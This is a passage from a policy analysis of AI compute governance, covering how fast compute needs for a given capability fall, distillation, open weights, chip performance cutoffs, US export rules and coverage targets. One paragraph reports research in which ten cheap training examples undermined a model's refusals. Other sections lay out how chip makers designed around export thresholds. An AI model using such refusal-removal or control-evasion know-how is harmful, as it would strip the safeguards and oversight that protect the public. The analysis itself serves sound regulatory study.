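N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants, including E, the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. To represent progress, the researchers replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the year, then estimated the growth rates using 231 models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4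 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The estimate covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a later study from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimated that the training compute needed for a fixed capability fell about sixfold a year. It combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 standard tests into a single scale of capability, C. It assumed that C = k log F + b, where F is training compute, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. It estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale, and the average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year,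 which gives a yearly reduction in compute by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six.

The estimate of k uses only twelve models, so the result is fragile. The estimated yearly gain is fourfold using only the Llama 2 family and twentyfold using only the Llama 3.1 family. With statistical error included, it ranges from 1 to 50 times.

The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. The author divided an index that averages ten tests into levels. For each level, he fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on an average weighted by the author's judgement. His best guess, which also draws on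 other research, is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

These estimates differ partly because they count different savings. Ho and Denain's team excluded models known to have learned from a stronger model's outputs, whereas MIRI included them. MIRI's choice suits a regulator worried about imitators, who will use whatever help is available. The lower estimates are more relevant for an actor trying to go beyond the frontier, who has no stronger model to learn from.

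Other evidence favours the lower half of the range. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models and found that progress shared across the industry cut compute needs by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. Training compute fell faster for the smallest model from a major developer that could pass a low bar on a test of general knowledge. It dropped 50-fold in little more than two years, or close to 8,000-fold with small developers included. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews most of this literature and estimates that compute needs fall tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

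### A 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP capability after three years

Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train today, which is 32,500 H100s running for 90 days. The table shows what happens if each rate continues, including how long it would take until each of two smaller clusters could do the training in 90 days. One has 10,000 H100s, around the size below which satellite detection becomes unreliable. The other has 16 H100s, the registration limit in MIRI's proposed treaty.

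| Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP needed after three years | H100s for 90 days | Time until 10,000 H100s are enough | Time until 16 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1,200 | 13 months | 6.9 years |
| 6× | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 150 | 8 months | 4.3 years |
| 16× | 2.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 8 | 5 months | 2.7 years |
| 60× | 4.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> | fewer than 1 | 3 months | 1.9 years |

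Even the slowest rate would make a coverage target very hard to meet. To leave fewer than 1,200 H100-equivalents ungoverned in a country with 3.5 million, inspectors would have to account for about 99.97% of them. At a rate of 16-fold a year, they would have to be able to find a single server.

Declared data centres would also become a problem as training became more efficient. Under a fixed cap of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, they could legally train models as capable as today's 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP models after about two years if efficiency improved threefold a year, or 15 months if it improved sixfold. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI, concludes that a restraint lasting more than a few months would need some limits on AI research as well as on chips. Barnett thinks such limits would be easier to enforce because few researchers can advance the frontier, but admits that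 states might refuse inspectors access to classified research programmes.

### Why the trends may not continue

The last row of the table implies that one H100 could reproduce a frontier-scale capability in two weeks. That is hard to believe, and there are good reasons to doubt extrapolations this long.

Some of the measured progress is noise. MIRI's method picks the most efficient model at each capability level, so underestimating one model's compute can determine the whole trend. An early version gave 200-fold a year because of incorrect figures for a couple of models, and the published version still gives 30,000-fold at one level. A trend also looks too steep if it starts with an unusually inefficient model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level as Grok 3 about a week later with much less compute, but training methods did not become ten times more efficient in that week. Developers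 also tune new models to do well on popular tests, which exaggerates progress if the skills don't carry over to real work.

Better data probably explains a large part of the efficiency gain. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, so tenfold progress each year would imply a million-fold difference in efficiency. A writer for Epoch AI doubts that the modest differences between the two models' algorithms could account for this. He gives much of the credit to filtered and computer-generated training data, on which leading companies spend billions of dollars. A covert project that obtained the chips might still lack this data.

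Some inventions also save more compute in large runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest standard and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. If much of the past gain came from using the same few inventions at ever larger scale, an actor confined to small clusters would benefit less than the trend suggests. However, the experiments used at most 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the run in the example.

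This dependence on scale would help a regime that limits compute, because the limit would also slow the fall in compute requirements. In an extreme version of the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), capabilities eventually stagnate if training compute stops growing. The paper adds that researchers under a lasting limit might instead learn to make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do.

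Leading developers' secrecy about their methods may hold back small actors too. Mertens et al. estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and that Microsoft used it 60 times as efficiently as they did. A hidden laboratory would probably start well behind the best methods unless it recruited staff from a company that had them or stole them.

Progress could also be faster than the trend if AI systems take over AI research. Barnett considers models that can do this especially dangerous because they could improve algorithms without a large training run. The Epoch AI author expects a shortage of compute to restrain this, but calls the evidence shaky.

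I would not plan around any single rate, and a regulator shouldn't either.

A safer approach is to assume at least threefold progress when setting the target, and to check every few months whether smaller models have caught up faster than that.

### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The teacher's answers are more informative than raw text, so the new model needs less training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. At the same ratio, an actor could reproduce most of the capabilities of a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP using 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which about 1,000 H100s could supply in 90 days. The ratio may not hold for frontier models, but distillation may still take much less compute than training without a teacher.

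Estimates of training compute usually count only the new model, not the teacher. Erben and colleagues would also count the compute the teacher uses to supply next-token probabilities during the new model's training. Even then, the total could be far below a threshold that the teacher exceeded.

Distillation requires somebody to train the teacher first. Epoch AI notes that it lets developers reproduce existing capabilities with less compute but doesn't open up higher ones. If controls stopped everyone from training a more capable teacher, distillation could not advance beyond what existing teachers can do. Developers can also restrict who uses their models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* mentions reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. Controlling access to the teacher probably does more to limit distillation than controlling chips.

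### Open models and further training

An actor who can download a model's weights (its trained parameters) doesn't need to pretrain one. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett. They would fit in the memory of 13 H100s, fewer than the 16 that an owner could keep unregistered under MIRI's proposal. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that people already run compressed versions of smaller models on consumer hardware.

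Further training can then add skills with a fraction of the original compute. The later-stage training that improved the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 took about 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a fifth of the model's total. An actor who started with an equivalent open model could do this later training in 90 days with 260 H100s at 40% utilisation, or about 1,000 at the 10% more typical of reinforcement learning. In the literature reviewed by Epoch AI, early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics tests by roughly as much as ten times the training compute would have improved them.

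Such gains can be narrow. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters that improved from 45% to 68% on school mathematics problems after extra training that used about 2% as much compute as its original training. But small models seem less flexible than larger ones when reasoning across many subjects, so an actor who wants broad expertise still needs to start from a strong model.

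Removing safeguards takes almost no compute. Gomes cites research in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to undermine a model's refusals. No limit on clusters could prevent such small training runs.

The lag between closed and open models therefore matters as much as the rate of algorithmic progress. If open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, as they seem to have done in 2026, an actor can wait four months and download a similarly capable model. Four months of algorithmic progress would help far less, because at yearly efficiency gains of 3-fold to 16-fold, training a comparable model would still take 40% to 70% of the original compute. Chip controls could block that training run, but they would achieve little if a developer released the weights of a comparable model.

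### More computation when the model is used

Developers can also improve a model's capabilities after training by letting it compute for longer before it answers, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. According to a reader's comment on MIRI's post, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 41 on the index without extended reasoning and 50 with it.

A model can need less compute to train but more to run. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed a Qwen model released seven and a half months earlier that had taken about ten times as much compute to train. But the newer model needed more compute to run because it generated many more tokens for each answer. A threshold based on training compute would reflect only the reduction in training compute, not the extra compute needed to run the model.

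That cost may be trivial for a single task. MIRI's author cites an experiment in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Doing the same work on a huge scale takes many more chips, because every copy of a model needs them. If one copy of a one-terabyte model occupies 16 H100s, a thousand copies need 16,000, and the computing equipment draws 23 megawatts. Satellites could detect a site that large. However, one copy can handle several requests at once, and running costs are falling quickly. Gomes reports that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years.

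Barnett thinks the use of AI models is much harder to control than their training. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to monitor even small clusters, and developers could not easily prove that they had deleted every copy.

### Small specialised models

Some dangerous capabilities may never have required a large training run. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) puts AlphaFold's training compute at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, a thousandth of the US reporting threshold for biological models. A single H100 at 40% utilisation could do that much computation in three days. Similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon, although they would still need expertise and a laboratory.

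Pilz and his co-authors nevertheless expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models. Chip coverage could then still matter for biology, for instance if the main danger came from a general model guiding a novice through laboratory work, but it would not constrain specialised design tools.

### Does efficiency defeat compute controls?

Sceptics such as the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argue that compute controls become less effective as these routes improve. Erben and colleagues support controls but accept part of this argument. They write that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened as developers rely more on later-stage training, generated data and longer reasoning. Gomes objects that thresholds based on training scale do not account for what happens after a model's release. He fears that restricting open models would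 push users towards providers and machines that nobody supervises.

Gomes would keep open models and put safeguards in the chips that run them. That could help with future hardware, but the chips already in use lack them, and many can run a capable model. His proposal therefore has to cover more hardware than a limit on training does.

The main counterargument is that efficiency also helps those with the most compute. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, which lets more actors reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, which raises the level each actor can reach. An improvement that lets a small laboratory match last year's best model also lets a company with a thousand times the compute go further. Large compute holders should therefore discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and governments that oversee these holders should get some warning.

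The evidence from Mertens and colleagues supports this. They attribute 80% to 90% of frontier performance to training compute, even though better methods greatly reduced the compute needed to reach lower levels. Their data end in March 2025, before most of the recent growth in reinforcement learning, so the share may have changed since.

If a model is already good enough to cause a particular harm, a better model in other hands may not prevent it. For example, Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a much stronger model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a fairly weak protein model. Their argument is a good reason to watch large developers, but a weaker reason to expect chip controls to keep a known capability scarce.

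### Which dangers chip coverage can reach

Coverage is most likely to prevent capabilities beyond the current frontier. An actor seeking such a capability can't distill it from an existing model or download weights that already have it, and needs chips for experiments as well as for the final training run. Coverage could also prevent harms that depend on running thousands of copies of a large model at once.

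Once a capability exists in a closed model, coverage can only delay others from reproducing it. At yearly gains of 3-fold to 16-fold, an actor with a hidden site of 10,000 H100s could reproduce a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP capability after 5 to 13 months, while an actor with 16 H100s would have to wait roughly three to seven years. Governments could use that time to prepare defences, but theft or publication of the weights would end the delay at once.

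No realistic target for hardware coverage would capture small biological design tools, or open models that a few people run on a few chips. Reducing their dangers depends on what developers choose to release and on defences against the harm.

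## Choosing the performance cutoff for governed chips

Any rule meant to constrain large training runs must state which chips it covers. "Powerful AI chips" is too vague for a manufacturer or customs officer to apply, so lawmakers choose a measure of performance and a cutoff. Chips above the cutoff must carry the governance feature or have an export licence, while those below it stay ungoverned no matter how many one owner collects.

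The United States has the most experience with such cutoffs. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, has revised them repeatedly since October 2022. Its cutoffs determine which chips need a licence for export, but a rule requiring security features would involve the same choices.

### How the United States measures a chip

The main American measure is total processing performance, or TPP. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the calculation as twice the chip's peak multiply-accumulate rate, times the bit length of the operation. A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication and one addition, so doubling the rate gives ordinary operations per second, counted in trillions. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its rating is

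**TPP = 989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832**

Its 8-bit speed is twice as high, so 1,979 × 8 gives the same rating. If the formats give different results, the highest one counts, so a manufacturer can't lower a chip's rating by quoting its speed in a different number format.

The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the silicon that does the processing. An H100 has 814 square millimetres of this silicon, which gives a density of 19.4. This measure prevents a company from evading the TPP cutoff by dividing a powerful design into smaller chips. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of only 3,958, but its density would still be 19.4.

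The current levels date from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). They belong to export category 3A090, which covers any chip that meets at least one row of the table.

| Part of the category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
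| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. The exemption mainly helps gamers.

A performance cutoff relies on somebody reporting the TPP honestly. A factory that makes chips to a customer's design may not know how fast the finished chip will be, and TSMC made millions of dies that ended up with Huawei. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) revised the 3A090.a entry partly for this reason. Factories must now presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled data-centre chips until somebody shows otherwise. In November 2026 the bureau removed two ways of overcoming that presumption for designers from China and some other countries. In *Controls In The Cloud* (2026),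 the law firm Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers of advanced chips unless they already have approval, so stricter checks also affect companies in friendly countries.

### How Nvidia designed chips around the cutoffs

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a data rate to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 met both limits, with a score of 4,992 and a data rate of 600. For Chinese customers, Nvidia introduced the A800, which kept the A100's arithmetic speed but had a data rate of 400 gigabytes per second. It similarly cut the H100's data rate from 900 to 400 to make the H800, which still had a processing score of 15,832, more than three times the limit.

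DeepSeek nevertheless trained V3 on H800s. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation for these chips, which means a developer would need 1.1 to 2.7 times as many as at 40%. The limit therefore made training more expensive but was too weak to prevent a large run.

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the communication test and adopted the limits in the table, which covered both the A800 and the H800. Nvidia's next design for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just over 1% below the 2,400 limit. Its processor has the same area as the H100's, so its performance density is 2.9, also slightly below the 3.2 limit for that measure. But its connections to other chips are as fast as the H100's, and it has more memory (96 gigabytes compared with 80) and faster memory (4 terabytes per second compared with 3.35).

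The H20 does arithmetic much more slowly than the H100 but has more memory bandwidth. It would take 217,000 H20s to match the arithmetic speed of 32,500 H100s, the number assumed earlier for a 90-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but only 27,000 to match their total memory bandwidth. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip with similar memory or communication bandwidth.

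A January 2026 rule limits memory bandwidth directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaces a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales of some chips to China. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The Bureau gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, which is 0.4% below the limit.

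This time the government apparently chose the two chips before it set the limit. According to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump had announced a month earlier that he would allow their sale in exchange for a 25% fee. The 21,000 limit is therefore weak evidence of how much computing power is dangerous.

How a rule combines its limits matters as much as where it sets them. In 2022 a chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by lowering one. Under the January 2026 rule, a chip that exceeds either limit does not qualify for the easier review. A governance rule should likewise set separate limits on arithmetic, memory bandwidth and communication, and cover any chip that exceeds one of them. This would also cover some chips that are poor at training, such as those built for scientific work that needs fast memory.

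### What falls below a cutoff

The 32,500 H100s have a combined TPP of about 515 million. Dividing that total by a cutoff gives the number of chips just below the cutoff that would provide the same arithmetic throughput.

| Cutoff (TPP) | Familiar chips near the cutoff | Chips just below it that match 32,500 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | Nvidia RTX 4070 gaming card, about 1,900 | 322,000 |
| 2,400 | H20, 2,368 | 214,000 |
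| 4,800 | A100, 4,992; RTX 4090 gaming card, about 5,300 | 107,000 |
| 21,000 | MI325X, 20,919; H200, 15,832 | 24,500 |
| 36,000 | B200, 36,000 | 14,300 |

At a cutoff of 21,000, an actor could do the run with fewer chips than if it used H100s. Such a cutoff might slow a competitor or raise its costs, but it would not prevent a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

A lower cutoff increases the power and money needed to train with chips below it, as a comparison of the H20 with the H100 illustrates. Each H20 draws up to 400 watts, compared with 700 for an H100. The 217,000 H20s would draw 87 megawatts, compared with 23 megawatts for the H100s, excluding the rest of the servers. Press reports in 2024 put the H20's price at roughly $12,000 to $15,000. At those prices, the H20s would cost $2.6 billion to $3.3 billion, compared with about $1 billion for the H100s.

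The number of switches would grow faster than the number of chips. In a common design that uses 64-port switches and gives every chip its own port, 32,500 chips need about 2,500 switches and 217,000 need about 24,000, because the larger network needs an extra layer of switches. Slower chips have less data to exchange, so several could probably share a port, which would reduce the number of extra switches.

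A company might abandon a project that cost three times as much, but a government that considered the model vital to its security probably would not. The roughly 1.5 million H20s that Chinese customers bought could together perform almost seven times as much arithmetic as 32,500 H100s. Those chips had many owners, but their total shows that sales below a cutoff can add up to several frontier clusters.

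The penalty also depends on performance density. The H20 is inefficient because Nvidia had to use a full-size processor to deliver a fraction of the H100's speed. If the rule had limited only TPP, a manufacturer could have sold small, efficient chips that needed little more silicon or power than H100s for the same total performance, and the main penalty would have been the larger network.

A regulator can estimate a suitable cutoff by asking how many weak chips one actor could link:

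**cutoff = (H100s the run needs × 15,832) ÷ weaker chips one actor could link**

If the best-placed actor could link 100,000 ungoverned chips, a cutoff of about 5,100 would barely prevent a 90-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If the same actor trained for a year, the run would need 8,000 H100s and the cutoff would have to fall to about 1,270. The formula assumes that weak chips reach the same utilisation as H100s. They probably wouldn't, so these cutoffs are somewhat stricter than necessary.

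Even a cutoff of 5,100 would include the RTX 4090, a gaming card that Nvidia launched in 2022 at about $1,600. The export limit of 4,800 included it, and Nvidia responded with a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090D. A cutoff of 1,270 would include many mid-range gaming cards, so millions of people would own computers with a governance feature. O'Gara and colleagues expect monitored chips to arouse suspicion, which would then be much harder to overcome.

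Exempting gaming products, as O'Gara and colleagues recommend, avoids this but weakens security somewhat. About 109,000 RTX 4090Ds have the same total TPP as 32,500 H100s. They would make a poor frontier cluster, since each has only 24 gigabytes of memory and no fast direct link to the others. The exemption is reasonable if the aim is to constrain runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but less so if it is to prevent the much smaller runs that some treaty proposals would ban. The regulator should base the exemption on memory and communication speed, which engineers can test, and give little weight to how the manufacturer markets the product.

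### A limit on the total

A rule can also limit someone's total computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, does this for chips in foreign data centres. It is meant to stop companies based in China and other "countries of concern" from renting the American chips they can't lawfully buy.

A supplier needs a licence if it knows that controlled chips are going to a data centre that gives such companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' ratings. An H100 is rated at 15,832, so 758 of them, or 95 servers of eight, reach the limit. So do 334 B200s, 574 MI325Xs, or five racks of Nvidia's GB200 system, according to the National Law Review.

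At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s could complete 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 90 days and 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> in a year, just under the EU threshold. They could match the estimated training compute of DeepSeek-R1 in about five months, but would need more than ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The limit is strict compared with earlier American rules. The cluster-reporting trigger in Executive Order 14110 was about 130 times as high. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced, would have let each recipient import 26.9 million TPP a year under a licence exception for small quantities. That allowance was also far above the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

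Covered companies are those headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists China, Belarus, Cuba, Iran and North Korea among these countries. Holland & Knight adds that the rule also applies when a customer from elsewhere trains models for a covered company.

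Suppliers are expected to obtain the data centre's checks on its own customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses, the government presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. According to the National Law Review (2026), a data centre that later begins to provide this much computing power to covered companies must get authorisation, even for chips already installed. Data centres that were doing so before the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

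Splitting the chips between buildings doesn't avoid the limit if the sites work together. The rule counts "linked data centers" together, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Digital links count as well as physical ones. This suits a rule about training, because sites that train one model together have to exchange data. It is less clear whether the definition would cover sites that communicate only occasionally, as in the DiLoCo method. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up sites before the 19 January 2027 deadline.

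The limit excludes several kinds of computing power. The rule doesn't apply to data centres in the United States, where, by King's estimate, Chinese companies could rent a great deal. It also covers only chips in the controlled categories, so a foreign data centre full of Huawei chips made without American technology would presumably need no licence, whatever its size. Systems used exclusively to recommend products or content are exempt once the provider files a report. Their chips could also train a language model, so preventing misuse of the exemption depends on how well customers' use is checked.

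A limit on computing power also doesn't account for how long a customer uses it. A company with access to 1,000 H100s for one day would exceed the limit while completing only 3.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. A company with 750 could train for two years and complete 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, almost twice the EU threshold. Counting chip-hours as well as chips would close this gap.

Another of the bureau's controls may apply below 12 million TPP. The bureau now says that a 2023 rule always required a licence when a covered company was a data centre's main remote user, using more than half of its computing power. The National Law Review says this interpretation is retroactive and may surprise many companies. Morrison Foerster calls the government's claims about earlier arrangements contestable. If the interpretation is upheld, a small data centre serving mostly Chinese customers could need a licence.

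### Cutoffs per chip and on the total

A cutoff on an owner's total computing performance tracks risk more closely than a cutoff per chip. Under a total cutoff, 758 H100s and 334 B200s count about the same, so an owner gains little by choosing many weak controlled chips over a few strong ones. Universities and small firms can use the fastest chips without special duties, as long as they have few of them.

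But a manufacturer can't tell at the factory which chips will end up in a large cluster. A rule that requires a physical feature has to specify which chip models must contain it, because an owner can't add a secure feature to thousands of chips once the cluster is complete. Checking total computing power also requires reliable records of owners and renters, whereas anyone with a chip's specifications can check it against a per-chip cutoff.

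The sensible approach is to use both a low performance cutoff per chip and a separate threshold for total performance. The cutoff would determine which data-centre chips carry the feature, and the threshold would determine which owners and renters have to report or accept inspections. A laboratory with eight H100s would own governed chips but have almost no obligations. This approach would spread the cost of the feature over many chips, and officials could later lower the threshold without waiting for owners to replace their hardware.

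A reporting requirement in the November rule could help with the records. The rule requires a licence to ship chips to Malaysia and four other countries, but exempts recipients with American headquarters. According to the National Law Review, exporters must report these exempt shipments monthly, naming the parties and giving each product's TPP and quantity. Officials could add up these reports by owner, though they would still need to know about resale and rentals.

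### The bills before Congress

In December 2026 Congress was close to adding two more measures based on the performance of individual chips. The journalist Maggie Eastland reported that the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. As introduced in 2025, the bill covered chips in category 3A090, computers containing them and a few related categories. It gave the department 180 days to require location verification on these products before export, and it would have required exporters to report any sign of diversion or tampering. The final version may define the chips differently.

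If the definition stays the same, the levels in the first table would determine which exported chips can be located. The H20 would not be covered, nor would any chip that stays in the United States, where most of the largest clusters are, although manufacturers might find it simpler to put the same mechanism in all their products. The mention of inventory monitoring is also a reason for caution. If owners could satisfy the law by keeping their own lists, their chips would not count as governed in the sense used here, because nobody else would verify them.

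The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also has provisions against remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. This cutoff would leave H200 sales to the licensing system, and 32,500 H200s have enough computing power for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days. The ban would keep the most efficient hardware from Chinese developers, but the size of the runs they could attempt would depend mainly on how many older chips the US government let them buy.

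Neither bill was law in early December. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach both to the annual defence bill, and Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) attributes the push to bipartisan criticism of how the administration had policed chip sales to China. The final text was not yet public, and both chambers still had to pass it. Eastland noted that the defence bill has passed every year for the last half century, so both measures had a good chance of becoming law.

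### Revising the cutoff

A fixed per-chip cutoff covers more ordinary products over time. The A100 was Nvidia's best data-centre chip in 2020, and by 2022 a gaming card had a higher TPP. Manufacturers will therefore press for the cutoff to rise with each generation. A regulator who agreed would leave increasingly powerful chips ungoverned, and an actor would need fewer of them for the same training run.

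Better algorithms require the regulator to lower the cutoff instead. If the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls threefold a year, the cutoff of 5,100 in the earlier example has to fall to about 1,700 after one year. For an actor willing to train for a year, it would have to fall from 1,270 to about 420, which is low enough to include the graphics chips in many gaming laptops. No government is likely to regulate those. At that point a cutoff per chip no longer works against the original danger, and the regulator has to rely on tracking total compute and who has the chips.

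Limits on total TPP are easier to revise because faster chips don't affect them much. Twelve million TPP represents about the same amount of arithmetic in any chip generation. To offset a threefold improvement in algorithms each year, the limit would have to fall to four million after one year, slightly more than one rack of Nvidia's GB300 system, and to 1.3 million, or 84 H100s, after two. The regulator would then have to consider whether screening that many small customers was still practical.

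TPP will also need occasional correction. The B300 is rated at 54,000 TPP and the B200 at 36,000, but the B300's advantage comes from 4-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit training the two are about equally fast, so the 223 B300s needed to exceed 12 million TPP would do about a third less work than 758 H100s. The measure is too strict for the B300 now but could become accurate if developers learn to train large models mostly in 4 bits. Regulators should check which formats developers use and what utilisation they achieve before changing the number.

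These reviews need to be frequent, and officials should be able to act on them without a new law. The bureau took a year to close the gap that allowed the A800 and H800, and Nvidia sold H20s in China for more than a year before the government required a licence. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese buyers obtained more than three times as many H800s as the 90-day example requires. A revised cutoff can stop further sales, but it doesn't recover chips already delivered.

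## Setting the target: a share of all chips or the chips of particular actors

A performance cutoff determines which chip models a rule covers. Officials must still decide how many of those chips to govern, and whose. They could aim to cover a percentage of the world's AI compute, or the chips that particular actors hold or could gather.

The table assumes a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, roughly the world total at the end of 2025. For each percentage covered, it shows how many H100-equivalents remain uncovered and how large a training run they could support in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

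| Coverage | H100-equivalents left ungoverned | Largest run if one state holds them all (FLOP) | Largest run if 1,000 owners hold equal parts (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 million | 1.2 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 95% | 1 million | 3.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 3.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 99% | 200,000 | 6.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 6.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 99.9% | 20,000 | 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 6.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

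One state holding the last 0.1% of chips could complete a training run five times as large as could any one of a thousand owners splitting the last 20% equally. Judged by the largest run an uncovered owner could complete, 80% coverage can therefore be safer than 99.9%. For the late-2026 stock of about 50 million, every figure after the table's first column would be two and a half times as large.

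Real holdings fall somewhere between these extremes. A more general formula is

**coverage needed = 1 − N ÷ (s × W)**

The share of chips that governance must cover depends on the number of chips a training run needs, the world stock, and the share of ungoverned chips that the best-placed actor could gather. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP needs 32,500 H100s. With a world stock of 50 million, coverage must exceed 99.94% if one actor could gather all the ungoverned chips, 99.35% if it could gather a tenth of them, and 93.5% if it could gather a hundredth. For a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the figures are 99.35%, 93.5% and 35%.

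Nobody can measure s directly, and it probably rises with coverage. Owners with nothing to hide will register first, so the last few per cent of chips will belong disproportionately to actors who want ungoverned compute. A regulator who estimated s at the start and never revised it would set the target too low.

### The case for covering almost everything

In MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025, Scher and colleagues set out near-total coverage in unusual detail. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at all cognitive tasks) until researchers know how to make it safe. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, which might last decades. If one training run anywhere could cause extinction, a regime that misses one capable actor has failed, however many others it covers.

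The draft bans new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and bans using more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train an existing model further. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Governments can't recall those models, but Scher and colleagues think governments could stop developers from making large changes to them. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to give written approval for any run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

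Any set of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Two servers of eight H100s each would be exempt, but a third in the same building would bring all three under the rule. Chips in different buildings would count together if their owner networked them to share work.

The number 16 follows from the caps. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s complete about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in a year, so they would need five years to reach the 10<sup>24</sup> ban. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, in which case an unmonitored owner could reach the approval threshold in 7.3 days and the ban in two years.

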